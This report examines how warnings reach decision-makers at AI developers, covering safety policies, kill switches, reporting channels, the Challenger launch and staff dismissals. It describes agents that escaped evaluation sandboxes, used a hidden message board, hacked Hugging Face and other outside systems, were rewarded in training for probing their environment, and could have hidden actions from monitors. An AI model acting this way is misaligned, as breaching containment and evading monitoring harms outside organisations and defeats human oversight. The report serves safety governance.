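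The objection is that companies in a race can each cite the others. A's release becomes part of the baseline that excuses B's, which then helps to excuse A's next model. The company making the claim also has to judge rivals' private safeguards from outside. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic gave up its first policy's commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. thezvi calls the replacement "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic had earlier offered to slow down if every rival did too, which Tech Trenches described as a pledge it would never have to keep.

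The argument is a reasonably strong reason not to stop permanently, but a much weaker reason to lower a particular safeguard, because keeping a good filter on a model rarely makes a company fall behind its competitors. OpenAI's clause concerns safeguards, so its conditions should be harder to meet than Anthropic's. Anthropic's extra approvals are a better protection than OpenAI's public notice because they come before the decision, but they also depend on the company admitting that it relied on the argument.

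Both companies now say that common rules would be better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools to coordinate the pace across companies and countries. In September, according to Siddiqui, Altman discussed a voluntary pause with rivals in a conversation with staff. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most powerful models that month despite the competitive disadvantage, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, which summarises a statement the company published on 30 November. In the statement, OpenAI proposes that every developer should have to show adequate protections before passing each new level of capability, so that cautious developers don't lose out commercially.

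### Directors who may consider only the mission

When the directors of OpenAI's business make decisions about safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This rule is one of 20 concessions OpenAI made so that the attorneys general of California and Delaware would allow its restructuring. The restructuring, completed in October 2025, turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company that has a stated public purpose as well as shareholders.

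The Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit that controls the corporation, can require protective measures and halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's court case with Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for information had caused delays many other times. He also said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, calls this encouraging but notes that the details of when and why are unknown.

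The same critics doubt that OpenAI is keeping to the terms. Their concerns include:

- OpenAI has not explained publicly which decisions count as "safety and security", so nobody outside knows how far the duty extends.
- The committee's members work part-time, and there is no public sign that they have staff of their own for oversight.
- Kolter was the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board alone. OpenAI had a year to name a second, and ten months in it had not done so.
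- Two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

Critics also argue that the events before the Hugging Face incident give reason to ask whether staff were basing their decisions only on the mission. Most of the relevant facts are private, so none of this proves a breach, and the critics largely accept that. But OpenAI could easily answer several of their points by publishing the contract wording that sets out the committee's rights and naming the people who work for the committee.

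A director who fully complies with a duty to consider only the mission can still give weight to revenue, by reasoning that OpenAI can fulfil its mission only if it stays ahead, and that it needs revenue to stay ahead. Anthropic makes a similar argument for continuing when rivals do. A director could sincerely believe this, but an outsider would find it very hard to distinguish from ordinary concern for profit. The duty would have more force if directors had to write down any such argument and explain why they think the particular delay under consideration would endanger the company's position.

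The duty also applies to senior decision-makers, who act after others have prepared the evidence. In the invented case, a director could properly ignore the penalty in the customer's contract, but the contract would already have influenced the result because the testers chose a small, fast trial to suit the launch date.

### Does anyone's pay depend on safety?

There is little public evidence that AI developers tie pay to safety results. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework links bonuses to them. The closest example is OpenAI's guideline that research leaders should answer for a training run's safety case in their performance reviews, since those reviews presumably affect their pay.

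Microsoft has gone further, though on cybersecurity rather than the dangers of AI models. After serious breaches of its systems, its president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that a third of the individual performance part of each senior leader's bonus would depend on cybersecurity. This shows that a large technology company can write such a rule.

Boeing changed its bonuses only after another accident, in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Financial results had previously made up 75 per cent of the annual bonus in its commercial aircraft division, and Boeing then made safety and quality count for 60 per cent. In February 2024, an expert panel reported to the Federal Aviation Administration that Boeing had reduced the opportunities to interfere with employees who do checks on the regulator's behalf, but that managers could still retaliate against them through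 salaries and through the rankings that decide who loses work first.

A safety bonus that depends on having few incidents gives staff a reason not to report them. Holmström and Milgrom's model also predicts that staff will neglect the parts of safety the company can't measure. It would be wiser to reward conduct that someone can check, such as finishing a trial properly or reporting a fault early.

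Shares are a harder problem than bonuses. A tester with no revenue target may still own stock whose value depends on the next launch, and so may the executives who approve that launch. Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers of its Risk Reports from having any financial interest in the company, but it has no such rule for the two executives who approve the reports. Since November, the value of the company's shares has been publicly available each day.

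## How does a warning reach someone who can stop the work?

At OpenAI, an alarm about a model that is misbehaving mid-run goes to three teams at once, and they are supposed to pause the run unless they can rule out danger within half an hour. Doubts about a decision are passed on more slowly. Anthropic employees who think the company has broken its safety policy can choose whom to tell, and the board gets an update on such reports every quarter. Neither company appears to have published a rule that delays a launch until someone with the power to stop it has answered staff objections. The engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch in 1986 had no such rule either, and their warning never reached the officials who made the final decision.

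### When a run is going wrong

Warnings can get lost when one team has to decide whether to bother another. Under the alarm rule that OpenAI described in August 2026, no team has to make that decision, because the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams together. But the rule doesn't specify who must pause the run if the teams disagree, or if each waits for the others.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying, and the half-hour deadline for pausing the run starts only after that alert. A run could therefore continue for an hour after detection before anyone has to pause it.

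On 20 September, an AI agent in training found a way out of its closed environment and reached a public chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, a Spanish-language news report, the monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run did not stop automatically as OpenAI had expected. There was confusion about whether to stop it, and nobody was sure enough of their duty to act until someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later. If the alarm met the standard in the August rule, the teams should have paused the run about two hours sooner.

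In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each job gets an identification number, which it must send with every request for model output. The software that runs the model checks the number with Control Room before it answers. After a stop order, Control Room rejects the job's requests, and the job stops getting output within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, the software denies every request, so research halts.

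OpenAI put the switch in this shared software because researchers write their own experiment code and change it often. A stop instruction inside that code might fail, or a researcher might remove it by accident. With Control Room, stopping a run doesn't require the cooperation of the team that owns it. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, either a researcher or the monitoring system can give the order. This authority is broad for a company whose safety staff cannot block a release.

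A fast switch does not shorten the time people take to decide whether to use it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is reassuring only if the people paged would have acted, and in September they took hours to act.

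One answer is to stop the work without waiting for a person to decide. OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An automatic stop spares a junior employee from halting an expensive run on their own judgement, but it depends heavily on the monitor being right. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how often it uses Control Room or how many stops followed false alarms. If false alarms are common, researchers will press for a less sensitive monitor. The company also needs a rule on who may restart a job, because otherwise a research lead could overrule the alarm by restarting the job at once.

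Anthropic has put more effort into testing whether its monitors can spot sabotage. The monitors can flag suspicious behaviour, stall risky actions and alert staff, according to Axios, but the company's scaling policy sets no deadline for a pause. This order of work arguably makes sense, since a 30-minute rule achieves nothing if the monitors miss the sabotage, and in Anthropic's own trials they missed half of 40 simulated attacks.

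The software company Salesforce sells its customers a switch that lets an operator stop one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company's account. Staff who are unsure will probably be more willing to stop something small than something large, so graded switches like this could get people to act earlier.

### Reporting a broken rule

None of this helps a tester who thinks a planned launch is a mistake. No monitor covers the launch meeting, so the tester has to persuade people.

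Anthropic has a formal channel for reporting possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff can report anonymously or under their own names. They can choose among recipients who include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive outside the officer's reporting line. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breaches it confirms, record its findings and protect the person who reported.

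The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate. This is the best feature of the system, because executives could otherwise keep an awkward complaint from the directors by rejecting it. When the company confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may tell the public.

In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated version of its detailed reporting policy, with more channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Many people who are worried about something are unsure whether it is a violation, and asking informally is easier for them than making an accusation. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of the company, to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

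A complaint only about the chief executive is not guaranteed to reach a board member, even though the chief executive makes the largest decisions jointly with the officer. Filing a report also doesn't delay anything. If an employee reported a breach ten days before a launch, the directors might first read about it in a quarterly update two months after the model went on sale.

The channel's narrow scope is a bigger limitation. When Anthropic published the reporting policy, AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, pointed out that it covers only suspected breaches of the scaling policy. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not made public at the time.

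A breach is also easiest to identify when the rule is specific. In 2024, when Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found lapses that anyone could check, such as a round of tests that finished three days late. The 2026 policy relies much more on judgement. In the invented case, suppose the two approvers read the inconclusive weapons trial and decided to launch anyway. A tester who thought this reckless could hardly call it a breach, because the approvers made the judgement the policy requires.

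OpenAI published a general Raising Concerns Policy in 2024, and its Preparedness Framework directs employees there if they suspect a violation. In September 2026 it added a separate process for misbehaviour by models. Any employee can flag a suspected incident to the safety and alignment teams, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. OpenAI then reports clear cases publicly within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, while complex cases can take longer. These deadlines are much shorter than a quarterly update, and they make it harder for a manager to leave a report unread. But the process covers only the behaviour of models, so employees can't use it to report an executive's decision.

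| Route | What it covers | Who hears first | Deadline | Does it stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's alarm | A run that may have crossed a critical security boundary | Safety, security and research teams together | 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false | Yes, by default |
| OpenAI's incident process | Suspected misbehaviour by a model | Safety and alignment teams | 6 or 12 business days to publish, longer for complex cases | Not by itself |
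| Anthropic's noncompliance report | A suspected breach of the scaling policy | The officer, another executive or, if the officer is the subject, a director as well | A prompt investigation and quarterly updates to the board | Not by itself |

Other developers' policies are harder to compare, because the accountability commitments METR found in them do not necessarily give staff a named recipient for warnings, a deadline or a route to the board. Some employees are legally protected if they report a concern to the authorities, but this does little to help a tester get an answer before the first of the month.

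### The night before *Challenger*

Thirty-four engineers and managers held a conference call on the evening of 27 January 1986 about whether the space shuttle *Challenger* could launch the next morning. They were at Morton Thiokol in Utah, which made the booster rockets, and at two NASA centres, Marshall in Alabama and Kennedy in Florida. Rubber rings sealed the joints of each booster against hot gas. The forecast was for a freezing night, and Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly. In the coldest launch so far, with the seals at 53°F (12°C), more gas had leaked past them than ever before. Thiokol recommended not launching below that temperature.

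Managers at Marshall challenged the evidence. Gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F (24°C), so the link with cold looked weak, and Thiokol had never before proposed a temperature limit for the seals. One manager asked whether Thiokol expected them to wait until April to launch. The engineers had a strong suspicion and a few data points, much like the testers in the invented case.

Thiokol asked for five minutes off the call and took about half an hour. Two engineers argued again for a delay. A senior executive then said the company had to make a management decision, and told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers agreed to recommend the launch without asking the engineers to vote.

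When the call resumed, a Thiokol manager read out the new recommendation. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The people in Alabama and Florida could not see the engineers' faces, so many of them took the silence for consent. Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, Allan McDonald, refused to sign the recommendation, and a manager in Utah signed it instead.

Jesse Moore, the NASA official with the final say on the launch, never heard that engineers had objected. Later that night, two Marshall managers phoned the head of the shuttle programme about ice on the launch pad and bad weather for the ships that would recover the boosters. They did not mention the seals. Early the next morning they told Marshall's director about Thiokol's concern and said it had been settled, but the director was not in the chain of people who approved the launch. *Challenger* broke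 apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident thought it highly unlikely that the top officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. It blamed a flawed process and criticised Marshall's managers for trying to contain problems instead of reporting them to their superiors.

### How a warning disappears without a cover-up

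In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) argued instead that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, and that this made the accident more worrying. Her term "normalisation of deviance" describes how a group gradually accepts results it once thought abnormal. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the seals at all. When engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they studied it and judged the risk acceptable. Later flights came back with more damage, but each safe return was taken as evidence that the new level was acceptable too, and by 1986 some damage was expected.

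The same thing could happen with alarms about AI models. If staff investigate 50 alarms and all of them turn out to be false, they will probably look less carefully at the next one. Each dismissal would be reasonable, but together they would change what the team regards as an emergency.

Vaughan's other term, "structural secrecy", which Barkett and colleagues apply to AI companies, explains why Moore didn't hear about the seals. Information passed through several levels of review, and each level shortened it for the next. The Marshall managers believed they had dealt with Thiokol's doubts at their own level. As they understood the rules, they had to report a contractor's recommendation against launching, but Thiokol's final recommendation was to launch. They considered the withdrawn objection settled, so they left it out, as they did with hundreds of other settled questions.

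The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If managers hid the problem, a company needs more honest managers. If Vaughan is right, honest managers would do the same under the same rules, so the company has to change what the rules require them to pass on. Her account fits the evidence better on the whole, though she probably excuses the managers too much. The two Marshall managers had just spent hours arguing about the seals and could have mentioned them on the phone without breaking any rule.

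In the invented company, the head of safety might tell the launch meeting that the trial was inconclusive and that the team had no blocking concerns. Both statements could be true even if one tester had argued all week for a delay and then given up. To keep such objections from being lost, the company could require every recommendation to list the objections people had raised, including withdrawn ones, in their own words. The meeting could also ask each tester by name for a written view before the managers gave theirs, since a general question to everyone on the call is unlikely to reveal disagreement.

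### A launch that did stop

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is good recent evidence that a warning from inside the company can stop a release. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. After the model tested poorly on honesty and on acting without permission, the company confirmed on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, that it would not release it. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

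An improvement in the model made the decision harder. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* explains that the model had also become less "lazy", giving up on difficult tasks less often. Persistence makes an agent more useful, but it may also lead the agent to keep going when it should stop and ask. The capability and commercial teams could therefore have regarded some of the behaviour that raised safety concerns as progress.

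After OpenAI's August training pause, former OpenAI director Helen Toner had argued that what matters is whether developers give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not whether they delay for a fixed period (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The Astra decision does well by that test, since OpenAI gave up its launch date and went back to look for the cause of the problem.

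Two facts limit how much this case proves. OpenAI could still show customers another product at the conference, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it sold at a fifth of Astra's price. It also has not disclosed whether Jain made the decision or recommended it, or whether anybody argued for launching. The warning clearly reached someone who could stop the work, but outsiders cannot tell how it got there, or whether the same route would work again for a danger that customers never notice.

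### Staff who gave up on the inside route

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the leading developers were "gaming with our lives" by racing to build more powerful models. The criticism included OpenAI, where Coxon had previously worked. That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the risks were too great to keep up the current pace and urged the whole industry to slow down. Amodei was not replying to Coxon point by point, but he already shared much of the worry, which suggests that the problem was not a failure to get the message to the top. They differed over whether to keep working at the frontier in the meantime.

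Internal channels are not designed for that disagreement, because a company does not breach its safety policy by taking part in a race. Some employees have appealed to the government instead. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking US authorities to pace AI development. She guessed that the signatories were 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at frontier developers.

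Few people knew the inside route at OpenAI better than David Robinson, who resigned from the company. Robinson had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. The resignation essay criticises OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and strengthening their protections when problems appear. Robinson felt a duty to stay and fight for a different approach but thought this nearly impossible because everything moved so fast, Tom's Hardware reports.

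OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and it had done both within the previous two months. But Robinson's complaint was about the care the company takes between such pauses, which the reply didn't address. One person's account can't settle the matter, but it suggests that a company can respond to a specific alarm and still have no good way to learn that its ordinary pace is the problem.

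### The three dismissals

On 1 October, three days after it shelved Astra, OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers. Tomek Korbak worked on its safety team, and Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on alignment. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. The Wall Street Journal reported that this included passing material to an outside safety organisation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

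The researchers gave a different account in an open letter and in posts online. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which the company had let into its offices to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak says the company's stated reason for dismissing him was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, as Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

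OpenAI answered that its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It did not describe the breach, because it generally keeps such matters private. It said that the dismissals were unrelated to raising concerns and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so.

Some of the evidence supports the company. All three had publicly criticised the AI industry's direction for weeks while keeping their jobs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* quotes a post from 11 September in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he was allowed to say it. If OpenAI had wanted to silence critics, it could have acted then. Developers also have good reasons to control what information leaves the company, and safety staff handle some of the most dangerous information they have.

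According to thezvi, however, Korbak had been one of the louder voices inside OpenAI about problems with Astra, and he lost his job in the same week that the company admitted some of those problems. No public evidence shows that the two events are connected, but a colleague who noticed the timing would have had to take the company's explanation on trust.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule about documents, and managers may have enforced it more strictly because of who they were. Whichever account is right, the effect on other staff is much the same. The letter quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* describes former colleagues as afraid to work and speak in ways that had been normal until the week before. Safety staff have to talk to outside evaluators, and if they can't tell which conversations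 could get them fired, many will talk to evaluators less.

OpenAI could have reduced this damage without publishing anyone's personnel file. The board's Safety and Security Committee could examine the evidence and say publicly whether the breach was real and whether the company would have treated other employees the same way. Requiring the committee to hear from safety researchers before the company dismisses them would be better still. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the three addressed their letter to the committee, the board and the Safety Advisory Group, but they had already lost their jobs.

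## Where has reporting between teams failed at AI companies?

The best-documented failure happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, and the company published a 38-page account of it. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed AI agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board, and within days agents had broken into Hugging Face. Other developers have had similar incidents, and a company that publishes less about them does not necessarily have better internal reporting.

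Some failures had causes other than lost information. In September, OpenAI's staff got an alarm within minutes but took hours to act. In other cases, testers had too little time to find anything worth reporting, or a partner company went ahead without a safety review.

### What people at OpenAI knew before the breach

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep agents off the internet. It switched off some of the safeguards its customers' models have, to measure the models' full ability. Some agents escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July while looking for answers to the test. The table uses OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) to trace who knew what.

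| Date in 2026 | Who knew | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent was using a message board, and agents had reached the internet against the rules | OpenAI does not describe any report to incident managers |
| 27 June | On-call responders | Agents in an ExploitGym run were using the message board and moving through the network | They advised that the run did not need to stop |
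| 5 July | Incident responders and their managers | The internal software store that hosted the board had suffered a serious break-in | They repaired it, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Staff who contacted Hugging Face | Hugging Face had announced an intrusion the day before | They asked, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | Security staff | A new alert led back to ExploitGym, and then to Hugging Face | They stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

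The team that made the late-May observation had six weeks to pass it to someone who could use it. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom it told. But the company concedes that misbehaviour by agents does not always "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", which suggests why the observation might not have been passed on. A researcher may see an agent leaving notes for other agents as a curiosity, while a security engineer might recognise a breach of the network's rules. If neither has a duty to report it, other teams may well not hear about it.

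The 27 June alert is harder to explain, because the information did reach people who could act on it. The responders traced the activity to agents in the test and knew about the message board, yet advised letting the run continue. OpenAI gives no reason for their advice. Perhaps the activity looked like an expected part of the test, since agents in ExploitGym are meant to attack software.

Eight days later, the managers in charge of the next incident did not know that the message board existed. OpenAI had therefore lost track of the finding within its incident response as well as between departments. Staff may treat an alert that ends with "no need to stop" as settled, and they tend not to report settled matters to more senior managers. NASA's managers treated the engineers' withdrawn objection similarly on the night before the *Challenger* launch.

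OpenAI's shorter public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), also omits the decision of 27 June from its 16-step timeline. The summary was published on the same day as the technical report, but the two differ on blame. According to the technical report, some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, but in the summary OpenAI writes that they "should" have. "Should" implies that somebody had a duty to respond, and an accountability account would have to identify that person or team.

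On 5 July, the managers treated the break-in as a software fault. OpenAI closed the flaw, reported it to the software's maker and rebuilt the store, which also wiped the message board. This was competent security work, but it did not change how the agents behaved. By 8 July they were back on the internet with a new board. If the managers had known about the old one, they would have had a reason to ask, before anyone restarted the tests, why agents kept looking for a way out. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart. It now plans to specify who can pause a run, isolate a system or approve a return to normal.

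Information about the model's training might have helped too. During the weeks when agents could use the first message board, OpenAI was training the model that drove the break-in. When staff later reviewed the training records, they found that the model had probed its surroundings more and more over one training run, and had sometimes earned a reward for it. The capability function had this evidence in its records before the July test, but it seems nobody had looked for the pattern or passed it to the people running ExploitGym.

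The test's creators had suggested that some tasks might be impossible, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that rarely give up are most likely to look for a way around the rules when a task has no honest solution, so the people responsible for containment needed to know what the test's maintainers knew about these tasks.

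Some staff may have foreseen the general danger. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race*, people with knowledge of the matter said OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hack. These accounts carry less weight than the dated alerts in OpenAI's own records, because they are anonymous and were given after the event, when people remember warnings that came true better than those that did not.

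### Why nobody was watching the test

Before July, OpenAI's monitoring focused on frontier training and internal coding work and did not cover the evaluations in this incident. Chief scientist Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

That explanation describes a circular process. OpenAI based how closely it watched a model partly on its opinion of the model's abilities, but it ran tests like ExploitGym to find out what those abilities were. A new model could therefore get the least attention when the company knew least about it. The test also ran without safeguards that would have applied in ordinary use, so it needed more supervision than a customer's session.

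The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* relays a Reuters report based on four people familiar with the company's training procedures. They said that OpenAI often runs many evaluations at once, that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data, and that models under evaluation run on a separate system without monitoring by default. With this default, nobody has to decide to leave a particular test unmonitored, so there is no decision to record and no one to ask about it afterwards.

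OpenAI could stop work when it saw a problem. The day before the Hugging Face incident became public, it stopped another internal deployment after a model escaped its sandbox, The Decoder reports. In a post on long-running models, OpenAI says it tested new monitoring on past cases of internal misbehaviour as part of returning a model to use. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. This suggests that gaps in monitoring coverage were a large part of the problem in July, though the advice of 27 June shows that staff can see an alert and still let a run continue.

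OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. The rule would have covered the July test, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part in it. But to apply the rule to a new model, someone still has to judge its ability correctly before running the tests that measure it. OpenAI eventually aims to monitor all work in which a model has tools, which would make that judgement unnecessary. Until then, the company could make monitoring the default for every evaluation and require a named person to approve each exemption.

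### A faster alarm and a slow stop

OpenAI later ran its new monitoring on the recorded activity from July. In this replay, the system alerted security staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today. That would have been enough time for a person to understand the alert and end the test.

The replay is encouraging but weak evidence about the next incident. During its investigation, OpenAI had already used what it learned from the break-in to improve how its monitors recognised this kind of behaviour, so they should do well on the same case. An earlier alarm might not have ended the test anyway. OpenAI's responders had an alert in June, two weeks before the breach began, and the run continued.

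On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training escaped and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI found that the automatic stop failed and that the run continued for about two and a half hours after a staff member acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (27 September).

The dates and times OpenAI has published allow a rough comparison:

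| | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From internet access to the alert that led to a stop | About 11½ days | Within 15 minutes |
| From that alert to the first action to stop the work | About 5½ hours | A little over 2½ hours |

Between July and September, detection became more than a thousand times faster, while the human response time fell by roughly half. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the staff. In July they had to work out what a puzzling alert meant. The September incident was, according to OpenAI, "a lot less severe", so an immediate stop may have seemed less necessary. Even so, better monitors alone are unlikely to shorten the response much further.

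OpenAI's safety case for the September run relied on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, and the second held. To be convincing, the safety case also needed to show that detection would lead to a stop, but OpenAI does not list this among its assumptions. If its staff had written that step down, someone would have had to produce evidence for it, such as a recent test of the automatic stop or the name of the person who would act if it failed.

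The company's later response was much more cautious than its response in July, when it restarted its cybersecurity tests two days after discovering a serious break-in. This time it halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and decided never to resume training the model involved. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, writes that this was the first escape the company had reported since tightening its controls in August, and concludes that those controls were insufficient. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

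Later findings raise some doubt about the monitors themselves. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, reported in October on a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

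OpenAI has also had to notify outside organisations whose systems its agents entered. Kahn describes dozens more incidents that OpenAI acknowledged after July, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. By late October, the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. Altman admitted that disclosure had been slower than the company would have liked, because staff had to make sense of an enormous volume of activity logs. OpenAI had been recording what its agents did, but staff had to review the logs before the company could warn anyone.

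### When an outsider builds the test

Within weeks of the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Next Web reports that Anthropic's first disclosure, in July, concerned three Claude models that had gained access to real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

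By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models' instructions described their environment as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

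The models' conduct is only part of the explanation. Whoever wrote the instructions presumably believed the environment was closed, but whoever set up the network had left it open. Judging the models does not settle which of these people should have checked the network. The mistake is easier to make when the developer supplies the model and an outside company supplies the test environment, because each can assume the other has checked.

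OpenAI has described this division of work in an account of cybersecurity tests that outsiders ran on its models. In one, an environment belonging to the testing company Irregular was mistakenly connected to the internet. In another, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents had internet access but no explicit instructions about how they could use it. GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions outside that test, including using an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. AISI identified the missing instructions as a possible contributing cause.

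The three organisations involved in that incident each had a different part of the information, so the gap could appear even if none of them was careless. AISI knew how it had set up the test, OpenAI knew the most about how its model behaved, and the other developer was best placed to know what its agent had left behind.

A short written handover would have addressed much of this. Before a test begins, the developer and the tester could record who controls the network connection, who gives the model its rules, who watches the run, who can stop it and whom to call. The developer should also disclose relevant behaviour from training, such as a habit of looking for ways around restrictions. The same applies to less dramatic tests. An outside laboratory hired for the invented company's weapons trial, for example, could not have known about a late round of training unless someone at the company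 told it.

### Less time to find anything

Safety staff can have a clear route to the chief executive and still have nothing useful to report when a decision is due, if they have had too little time to test the model. In April 2025, TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing sparks safety concerns* relayed complaints from people who had tested OpenAI's models that they had six months to review GPT-4 before its release, while testers of the newer o3 were given less than a week. One person testing o3 called the change "reckless". Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* traces the story to the *Financial Times*.

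GPT-4's testers found some of its concerning abilities only after two months, and a test of less than a week could easily have missed them. Testing does get faster as companies automate it and learn from earlier models, so OpenAI lost less scrutiny than the fall from six months to a week suggests. But automation cannot shorten every test. A trial that measures whether beginners can learn a laboratory technique with a model's help has to last as long as they take to learn.

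These complaints come from anonymous testers who saw only part of the process, and they do not establish that longer testing would have found a danger in o3. The sources attributed the rush to OpenAI's desire to stay ahead of competitors, including developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Short tests are also hard to spot in the record. An executive who reads only the conclusion "We found no concerning abilities" cannot tell whether testing took six days or six months. An accountability account should therefore state how much time testers asked for, how much they got and what they left undone. The sycophantic GPT-4o update, launched that same month, was a different kind of failure. Its testers noticed something before launch but had no measurement to support their unease.

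### A test that skipped the safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. In 2024, the NZ Herald reported an allegation that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. The allegation came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI after losing "confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then acknowledged that it had used an early version.

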